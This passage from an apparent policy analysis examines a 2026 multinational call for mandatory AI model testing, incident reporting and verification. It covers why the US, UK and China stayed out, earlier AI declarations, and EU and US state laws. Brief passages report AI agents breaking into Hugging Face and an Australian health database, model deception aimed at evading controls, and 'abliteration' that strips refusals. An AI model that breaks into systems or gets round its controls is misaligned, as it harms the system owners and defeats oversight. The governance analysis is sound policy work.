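| United Kingdom | Not signed | Signed, according to the Dutch list |
| China | Not signed | Not signed |
| France | Signed by 24 September, according to reports | Signed |
| Japan | Not signed | Signed, according to the Dutch list |
| India | Not signed | On neither list |
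| Singapore | Signed at launch | On neither list |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed at launch | On neither list |

The British signature is not certain. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that Burnham joined the meeting, offered AISI's expertise and outlined his G20 plans, but does not mention that he signed anything. Downing Street published it before the Canadian list appeared, so Burnham may have signed afterwards. The Dutch list, which includes Britain, is probably right, because the Dutch government had no evident reason to invent a British signature.

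If so, Britain endorsed independent evaluation and incident reporting in a joint text seven weeks after staying out of the call, and committed to ensuring compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Less than four weeks later, its business secretary opposed a law requiring independent tests. The two positions are compatible because each government decides which standards it recognises. But the signature makes it even less likely that Burnham avoided the call because he objected to outside checks. The call still differs from the joint text in its use of the word "mandatory", the institution it proposed, and its launch on the eve of his meeting with Trump.

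The November declaration suggests that the United States had a broader objection. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign, even though the participants proposed no new institution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, while Google and Meta did not. Trump's dislike of an international institution would have been enough to keep him out of the September call, but it cannot fully explain why the United States stayed out of a looser text in November. Kratsios's warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" explains both decisions better.

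China's absence from the declaration is harder to interpret. Its government may have disliked the contents or preferred not to join a text drawn up in Paris outside the UN. Only five of the call's 20 original countries are among the nine on the Dutch list. Germany, Spain and Australia are missing, but that doesn't show that they have turned against testing since September.

### Japan and India

Japan gave no public reason for not signing the call, and no Japanese statement about it from that week has been found. Its position was clearer by November, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Macron's meeting that cutting-edge AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that international cooperation was essential. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, adds that her government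 wants to host an AI summit soon.

Japan has its own diplomatic project, as Britain, China and France do. Takaichi linked it to a "free and open Indo-Pacific", a Japanese foreign-policy idea that Beijing tends to see as directed against China. That may make it harder to attract a Chinese delegation.

Sources disagree on whether Takaichi signed the November declaration. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that she had called for more AI safety without agreeing to international rules. According to a picture caption, she did not sign the final document. The Dutch list, published on 10 November, includes Japan.

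Ziegler may well have relied on the earlier list of six countries, as Stanciuc apparently did on the evening of 10 November. Japan probably signed. An editor could conceivably have confused the country with Sakana AI, a Japanese company that appears on the Canadian list but no longer on the Dutch one, but an ordinary update is much more likely because Britain and Sierra Leone joined the Dutch list at the same time as Japan. If Japan did sign, its absence in September is weak evidence of any objection to independent evaluation or shared incident reports, and the reason for it remains unknown.

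India's government gave no known reason for its absence from the call, and its position on the text that week is not on record.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both invest heavily in AI, signed on the first day. Neither government is known to have explained why. The demand that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation would suit states that buy or host models developed elsewhere, but this is an inference from the text.

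The Emirates later joined a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from AI risks, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). This shows that the country was still willing to sign international AI texts, though child protection is much easier to agree on than the control of frontier models. Large investments in AI did not stop either government from asking for mandatory testing, at least in September.

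## Which earlier AI declarations the three countries signed

The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and another in New Delhi in February 2026, seven months before the call. Between the two, China signed a statement in Paris that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. None of the three objects to joint texts on AI as such, so an explanation of why they did not sign the call has to fit the texts they accepted as well as those they refused.

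### Bletchley, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and that people might fail to keep them under control, which is at least as strong a warning as the one in the September 2026 call.

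But the demands at Bletchley were much milder. The participants said that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing their systems. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They did not make tests mandatory or ask for testers from outside the company. Each government could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The participants proposed only a scientific research network and more cooperation through existing forums and future summits, not a new body.

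Norway and Finland are not on the Bletchley list. Britain capped the summit at about 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, so the two countries were probably not invited.

A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten AI companies. The list includes the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Of the earlier texts, this one is closest in subject to the call's demand that companies test their models. China may be missing only because Britain held the session without Chinese officials, so its absence does not show that it accepts principles but avoids testing.

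### Paris, February 2025, and the reasons for refusing

The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was larger and focused less on danger. According to CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, which made agreement harder. The statement's main priorities were wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, and environmental sustainability. Its signatories made no demands of frontier developers. They addressed safety in one short paragraph, where they praised the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul.

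Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed plans for observatories to study AI's effects on work and energy. None of these bodies would govern AI. But the signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies that the General Assembly had agreed to in 2024, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.

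The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan, Norway and Finland signed. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and four other countries from the Bletchley list are missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says multiple other Bletchley countries "refused to sign". They may have refused, but the list shows only that they are not on it. Türkiye signed the September 2026 call.

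On the day, a government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Downing Street denied following the Trump administration and said the decision was about Britain's national interest.

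The government repeated this account almost word for word in July, in a letter from a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), to a member of the House of Lords. She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and said the government still intended to introduce AI legislation.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked its reputation as a leader on safe AI by not signing. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work closely with American partners, although Downing Street had just denied that the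 decision was about the United States.

Birtwistle had a point, since a government that finds a harmless text too thin can usually sign it and ask for more later. But Britain's stated reason was at least respectable, because others also thought the statement was too weak. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and lacked ambition, and that Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

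Britain's reasons for refusing the Paris statement explain little about why it did not sign the September 2026 call. Britain had found the Paris statement too weak on governance and security. The call is more specific about governance and starts from security incidents, so Britain should have found it easier to sign. Britain could still have complained that the call lacked practical clarity, since the proposed institution has no timetable or forum, but it is not known to have done so.

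The United States gave no reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President Vance came closest to giving one in his speech on "AI opportunity", when he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off (Shivaram, NPR, 2025). According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

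The call does not mention diversity or the environment, so only the complaint about multilateralism also applies to it. The United States did not explain why it stayed out of either the earlier declaration or the call, and observers had to infer its reasons from a speech about AI in general.

The British and American governments therefore seem to have refused to sign the same text for nearly opposite reasons. The British wanted more in it on governance and security, while the Americans probably wanted less international governance altogether.

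### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly established the two bodies that the Paris signatories had supported. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives them limited powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they see a need. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Neither body deals with military AI, and neither can inspect companies or set standards.

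Under one provision that goes further, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. This gives some basis to Kratsios's later worry about dialogue drifting toward governance, though common understandings fall far short of rules.

The General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly record, so no country had to take a side. The United States could have forced a vote. At the same meeting it requested one on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It may not have approved of the AI resolution, but it did not object strongly enough to request a recorded vote.

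When the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026, normally a formality, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, with Ukraine saying it objected to an expert nominated by Russia.

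Two of the 40 experts were American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so a lack of American members was probably not the problem.

America's European allies and China voted for the appointments, AP (2026) reported. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building in poorer countries as a core issue. Britain neither opposed the appointments nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted for them. Its representative urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which suggests that Britain did not want the panel to fail.

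### New Delhi, February 2026

A week after losing that vote, the United States took part in the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and endorsed its declaration, as did the United Kingdom and China. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final list of endorsers, which has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

The declaration contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. The participants mostly "take note of" schemes that others may join, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. On security, the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and do not mention outside evaluators. They promise to respect national sovereignty, and they create no body with authority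 over anyone.

*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the American think tank Brookings, calls the American endorsement noteworthy because the United States had stayed out of the Paris statement. The endorsement is also a little surprising given what Kratsios told the same summit. He advised governments against joining efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintained an atmosphere of fear. The New Delhi declaration is close to purely symbolic, but the Trump administration evidently accepts symbolic declarations that impose no obligations and create no new institution.

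Britain's endorsement in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with the reasons its government gave for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi declaration contained even less on global governance than the Paris statement, and nothing on the harder questions of national security. Keir Starmer was prime minister both times, so either his government had lowered its standards within a year or the reasons it gave in 2025 were incomplete.

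### The record beside the call

| Text | Date | Kind of demand | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Shared principles and research; no new body | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Broad priorities; support for starting the UN panel and Dialogue | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| UN resolution creating the panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | Scientific reports and yearly talks; no power to make rules | No vote held | No vote held | No vote held |
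| UN appointment of the panel | February 2026 | Approval of 40 experts | Against | Almost certainly for | For |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Voluntary schemes; no body with authority | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| The call | September 2026 | Mandatory testing; exploring a new institution | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

Six texts are too few to separate the possible causes, because several things changed from one to the next. Between Bletchley and Paris, for example, the host, the main subject, and the British and US governments all changed. Some explanations still fit the record better than others.

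Which government was in office matters most for the United States. President Joe Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when Vance spoke in Paris. Shivaram notes that Trump had criticised Biden's more cautious approach to AI. The change of president is the simplest explanation for the American shift, but it cannot explain why Trump's administration refused one declaration in 2025 and endorsed another in 2026.

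Britain had three prime ministers over the period. Sunak, a Conservative, endorsed the declaration from his own summit. Starmer, who led a Labour government, refused one summit text and endorsed another, so Britain's answer can change without a change of leader. Burnham, also Labour, has not signed the call. China had the same leader throughout.

The strength of the demands explains only some of the three countries' decisions. All three endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which makes almost no demands, and none signed the September 2026 call, which makes the strongest. But the United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, even though it asked less of frontier developers than the Bletchley declaration had. The United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, which cannot tell any government what to do.

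The United States seems to have decided according to whether a text supports an international body for AI governance. The Paris signatories supported the UN panel and Dialogue, the February vote appointed the panel's members, and the leaders behind the call want UN members to explore another institution. Trump's administration refused all three, but in New Delhi it had no such body to object to.

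The UN vote and the New Delhi summit, a week apart, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The same US administration faced two nonbinding AI texts and rejected only the one that staffed a UN body. But the texts also came from different forums, so the comparison cannot show whether Washington would accept a standing body outside the UN. The August 2025 consensus is an exception to the pattern, perhaps because the administration had not yet decided how hard to fight. The US absence from Macron's November 2026 declaration also fits the pattern poorly, since the participants agreed only to explore a cooperation mechanism.

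Britain gave the same answer as the United States to all four texts outside the UN, so it looks as if it was following its ally, despite what Downing Street said in 2025. The matching answers could also be a coincidence, particularly since the two governments seem to have had opposite reasons in Paris. Britain took a different position from the United States on the UN panel, and probably on Macron's declaration, so it seems able to disagree on AI governance, at least when many other countries do too.

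Trump's administration may have cared about **who drafted the text**, since it accepted India's declaration but refused France's and the one from Norway and Finland. Kratsios used the New Delhi summit to announce new financing for American AI exports, so the United States had a commercial reason to show India goodwill. However, the European texts also supported international governance more strongly, and the administration might have refused the same words from India.

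China's absence from the call stands out because its record of support is the most consistent of the three. It endorsed texts from British, French and Indian summits and voted for the UN panel's members. Its willingness to join Western-hosted summits outside the UN counts against the idea that it stayed out of the call because it dislikes exclusive groups. The call differed from the texts China had accepted in at least two ways. Its signatories wanted mandatory testing and verification, and its authors gathered support by telephone in about a week, without a summit where Chinese officials could negotiate the wording. Either difference could explain China's absence from the Bletchley statement on testing equally well.

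## What the call can achieve without the countries that host most frontier developers

The leaders who signed the call govern large markets, but companies build few frontier models there. These leaders can decide what a developer must do before selling a model in their countries, but they have little control over a model that an American or Chinese developer uses only internally.

### Where the models and the computers are

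At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from three American developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Some signatories have developers of their own, such as Cohere in Canada, but none at this level. Dror Poleg, who charts data from the research group Epoch AI, found in August that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

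The hardware is almost as concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The signatories share the remaining 18 percent or so with Britain, Japan, India and many others. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the whole EU below 5 percent, and most EU members did not sign. The signatories' combined share is therefore well under a fifth.

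MUFG's newsletter gives China 15 percent. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the newsletter repeats an older estimate of something slightly different. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives China the same 15 percent for large chip clusters in May 2025.

Ownership matters as well as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, although that count ignores their size.

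One signatory, the Netherlands, controls a bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The Dutch government could in theory use this as leverage over every frontier developer at once. But that would start a dispute with the United States over a non-binding text, and nothing in the call suggests such a plan.

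Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, Epoch AI estimates, and its data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders, and their open-weight models run on anyone's computers. For governments such as Kenya's or Australia's, Chinese AI often means models that local companies have already downloaded.

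Britain's main asset is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. British law binds its offices and staff there, so a British signature would have brought a leading laboratory under a signatory's jurisdiction. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain plays only a marginal role in AI supercomputing, and that companies can rent computing power remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who uses it. Researchers in London can, for example, train a model on computers in Oklahoma. DeepMind's American parent company could also move the most sensitive work abroad if British rules became stricter than American ones.

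### Testing as a condition of sale

A host state can order a developer to test a model before anyone uses it. Other governments can bar the developer from selling an untested model in their countries, which is a weaker power. The EU already does something close to this under its AI Act, so it is the best guide to what the signatories could achieve.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which the leading models far exceed. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative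 inside it.

These duties apply to a company in San Francisco just as they do to one in Paris. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary. If the results are bad, it can restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

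This covers much of the call's first demand. The one gap is that the Act makes the developer responsible for evaluation but does not require an outside evaluator in every case. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The call's signatories want independent evaluation without these exceptions.

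The EU's AI Act predates the call and binds all 27 member states, whether or not they signed. The call could lead more countries to adopt matching rules. If Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye did so, a company that refused to comply would lose several more markets. A common standard would also make compliance cheaper, because one set of tests could serve every country that adopted it.

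The usual objection is that companies will stay away, as Britain's business secretary feared they would if his country legislated alone. In 2024 Meta did withhold some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If companies stayed away, hospitals and businesses in the signatory countries would lose tools that their American competitors have, and voters might blame the government before the company. Signatories have the most leverage when their combined market is large and the tests are quick. Countries with a combined market the size of the EU's can probably impose serious tests, but Iceland could not do so alone.

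Conditions of sale do not cover **models that a company uses only internally**. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. If the developer intends to sell the model, the Commission considers that the duties apply throughout the model's life, including training. But a developer could keep its best model for internal research and sell a weaker one, in which case the duties would cover only the weaker model.

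An open-weight model with systemic risk has to meet the same safety duties as any other, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The signatories of Macron's November declaration acknowledged this risk and named one method, "abliteration", which disables a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests (Government.nl's copy of the text). It would also be difficult to fine a Chinese laboratory with no office or income in Europe.

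Open weights have one advantage for the signatories, who can download and examine a model without anyone's permission. Evaluators in Oslo and Singapore could start testing a new open-weight Chinese model the day it appears and publish what they find. Testing after release would fall short of the call's first demand, but it would give governments without frontier developers some independent knowledge of what such models can do, and they could begin now.

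### Incident reports and the laws that already require them

To share an incident report, a government first has to receive one. The company usually knows first, and only a government with power over the company can make it tell. Several already do:

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
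- **California.** Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, will have 72 hours to report, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
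- **Illinois.** SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The United States did not sign the call, but some of its states already require part of what the signatories want, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The audits Illinois requires will be legally binding, unlike those in the White House Accord. Congress could still override the state laws, and the president has made clear that he opposes AI regulation.

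California's law allows officials to pass the reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services is to publish an annual summary with the identifying details removed. Australia could therefore wait a year to read about an incident in its own systems and be unable to recognise it from the summary.

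SB 53's definitions are also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it against its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they did it during a test, so a lawyer could fairly easily argue that the break-in did not qualify. A lawyer could say the same of the agent that entered an Australian database of health statistics in June, which the public learned about only in late September.

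Ursula von der Leyen's signature is probably the most useful one for the second demand. The Commission receives reports about any systemic-risk model on the EU market, including American ones, so it is the only signatory with a legal right to regular information from frontier developers. Because the AI Act has strict confidentiality rules, the Commission would need an arrangement with Canada or Kenya before it could share anything sensitive with them, but the signatories could negotiate one without the United States or China.

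Macron's declaration would widen information sharing a little. Its signatories recognise the value of sharing information on control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", both between companies and governments and among governments. Such early warnings would be more useful than reports of damage already done. But recognising the value of sharing is a much weaker commitment than a 72-hour deadline.

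### Verification without the host state

Verification depends more on the absent countries than any other part of the call does. To examine an unreleased model, an inspector needs access to a building or a computer system, which requires either authority under the host state's law or the company's consent. A UN institution would have neither by default. The Security Council can order states to cooperate, but the United States, the United Kingdom and China can each veto such an order.

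A company's consent may not be enough if its host government objects. The United States could stop a willing company from giving foreign evaluators deep access by restricting exports of model weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled such exports, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. The Chinese government would hardly need a written rule to block such access.

Some checking is possible from outside the host countries. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips are, without asking any government to open a data centre. An institution could do the same officially, with better data from its members. But such estimates can be imprecise. Epoch AI puts the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between the equivalent of 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Even with a perfect count, the institution would not know what a company had trained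 on its chips.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right, the technical obstacles are smaller than many governments assume, but someone would still have to give auditors access.

### What the company leaders asked of governments

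Without the host states, the signatories have to rely on the companies' consent. Three company leaders briefed the Security Council on 23 September, and Xinhua gives the fullest list of their requests.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards, fast incident reports and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new threats. He also said companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

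Taken literally, this applies before a company builds a model, which is stricter than the tests before release that the signatories ask for. It could also be very awkward for OpenAI, because AISI warned in November about the limits of current safety methods.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to the third demand when he proposed verification between states. He also asked for global standards to test models for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify others of incidents that matter for global security.

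Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Investigators would find these much more useful than a company's summary. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest of the world. Most signatories are on the weaker side of that divide. He proposed more open-source AI, which would suit a company that hosts open models, though other speakers might regard it as part of the problem. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and stories that spread fear.

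These were requests for governments to build something. In the remarks Xinhua reported, none of the three offered to open an unreleased model to evaluators chosen by foreign governments. Some companies went a little further in November by signing Macron's declaration, but under its loose promise on independent evaluation, each company still decides who gets access to its models. Neither list of signatories includes a Chinese developer.

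Testing with companies' consent produces results, as AISI's testing of American models shows. But a company can withdraw its consent just when the tests matter most, for instance when a competitor is about to release a stronger model and an evaluator wants another month for testing.

### An example: a model that stays in the laboratory

Suppose an American laboratory finishes training a model in March 2027 and discovers that the model can do most of the research needed to build its successor. The laboratory does not plan to sell the model, and puts thousands of copies to work on the next one. Suppose also that the institution described in the call exists by then, and that its members have made this ability a capability threshold.

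If the United States were a member, the laboratory would have to tell a federal agency about the model, and the US government would then tell the institution. Other governments could know within days. American officials would probably test the model first, perhaps with British or Norwegian evaluators, and share some of the results. They would almost certainly not give Chinese evaluators access, so the Chinese government would have to decide how much to trust an American summary.

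The members would then meet, but they could do little more than talk, because the signatories propose no power to forbid anything. Only the company or the American government could stop the work. The government might find this hard, since the AI employees who wrote to it in July were asking for the tools to do it. The other members could still press the American government in private, prepare their own defences against a much stronger model, and agree on what evidence they wanted before the work continued.

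Without the United States, fewer people would learn of the model and they would learn later:

- **California** might hear first. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A laboratory that crossed the threshold in early March could wait until June.
- **An outside auditor** hired under the White House Accord might find out, if its contract covered internal models.
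- **AISI** would know if the laboratory chose to tell it.
- **The European Commission** would have a claim to information only if the laboratory intended to put the model on the EU market.
- **Kenya**, which signed the call, would probably read about it in the news.

The laboratory would choose who tested the model. The signatories could call an emergency meeting, but they could discuss only press reports and whatever the company had published. They could threaten to keep the laboratory's future products out of their markets, which might influence a company that earns a lot in Europe. If the laboratory was renting computers in a signatory country, that government could stop the work done on them. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so the laboratory could probably manage without those computers.

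American membership would greatly affect who knows about the model and who can test it. It would have less effect on who can stop it, since the US government would hold that power either way. The loss of information is still serious, because if the model sped up research, the laboratory might build its successor in the three months before California's summary. Other governments would then be preparing for a model that was already out of date.

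The signatories would start with even less information about a Chinese laboratory's model, because they have no equivalent of California's public law or AISI's access to rely on. They might not learn what the model could do until the company published the weights and anyone could test it, by which time the weights could not be withdrawn.

### How analysts and campaigners judged the call

The day after the launch, the Dutch news site The Hague Insider wrote in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) that it was uncertain whether global rules could "ever be truly effective" without the United States and China. That doubt is well founded for verification, but it is less convincing for testing because the EU can already regulate American models without American consent.

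Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, criticised the week's appeals in *Statement*. He welcomed calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement. On 28 September his colleague Mark Brakel responded directly to the call by urging governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

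Aguirre's list shows that the signatories can act without the United States. Any of them could pass a licensing law or close its market now. But they can't impose the halt he wants, because AI that improves itself inside an American laboratory never has to enter their markets. Fewer countries would also have signed a call with his stricter demands, and the leaders had a week to collect signatures.

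Morten Goodwin, the Norwegian professor who had doubted that Støre's signature could steer an American company, was still positive about Norway taking the initiative, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance advancing on three scales during the high-level week: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new universal processes, where the other efforts might eventually converge. On that view, the call can start without the great powers, but it needs to produce something they might later find worth joining. A coalition with tested standards and a working system for sharing reports would have more to offer them than one with only a list of signatories.

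### Official steps since September

Two official follow-ups are known. In October the Norwegian government met specialists and organisations for its new strategy on AI and AI safety, and it will use their contributions partly to follow up the call, as Urke reported. Macron's declaration credits the call by name. No government is known to have started negotiations on the proposed institution.

The declaration names a body that could take up the second demand. The declaration's signatories recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain chairs and the United States belongs to, can make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". The September signatories asked for something close to this.

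## Landmines and nuclear weapons: two treaties begun without the leading powers

The leaders who signed the call cannot force an American or Chinese laboratory to test a model it does not release. Much therefore depends on whether an agreement can change the conduct of governments that refuse to join it. Two arms treaties provide evidence. The United States, Russia and China did not join the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but the United States followed much of it for long periods. None of the nine nuclear-armed states joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017, and none is known to have given up a warhead because of it.

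Britain joined the treaty banning landmines and destroyed its stockpile, but it rejects the treaty banning nuclear weapons and keeps its arsenal. A state's decision to join such a treaty seems to depend more on how much it values the weapon than on its general attitude to treaties.

### How middle-sized states got a mine ban

By the mid-1990s UN talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users of mines would not accept more. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada avoided the need for unanimous agreement. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a completed treaty banning mines. A coalition of small and middle powers then worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network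 of non-governmental groups, and avoided the UN's disarmament bodies.

Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, where delegates adopted the text in September 1997. The United States wanted changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula, and did not sign when it failed to get them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect in March 1999. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they may not opt out of any provision.

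Norway and Canada also backed the call in 2026, but it was a page of requests drafted in about a week. The mine treaty set duties and deadlines and took nearly a year to negotiate.

### What the members achieved

The treaty has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an AP story. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's yearly research report, states that 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres and 115,000 antipersonnel mines were cleared in 2025.

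Few countries still make antipersonnel mines. ICBL-CMC lists 12 countries outside the treaty that make them or have not ruled out doing so. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. China is on the list but is not known to be producing them.

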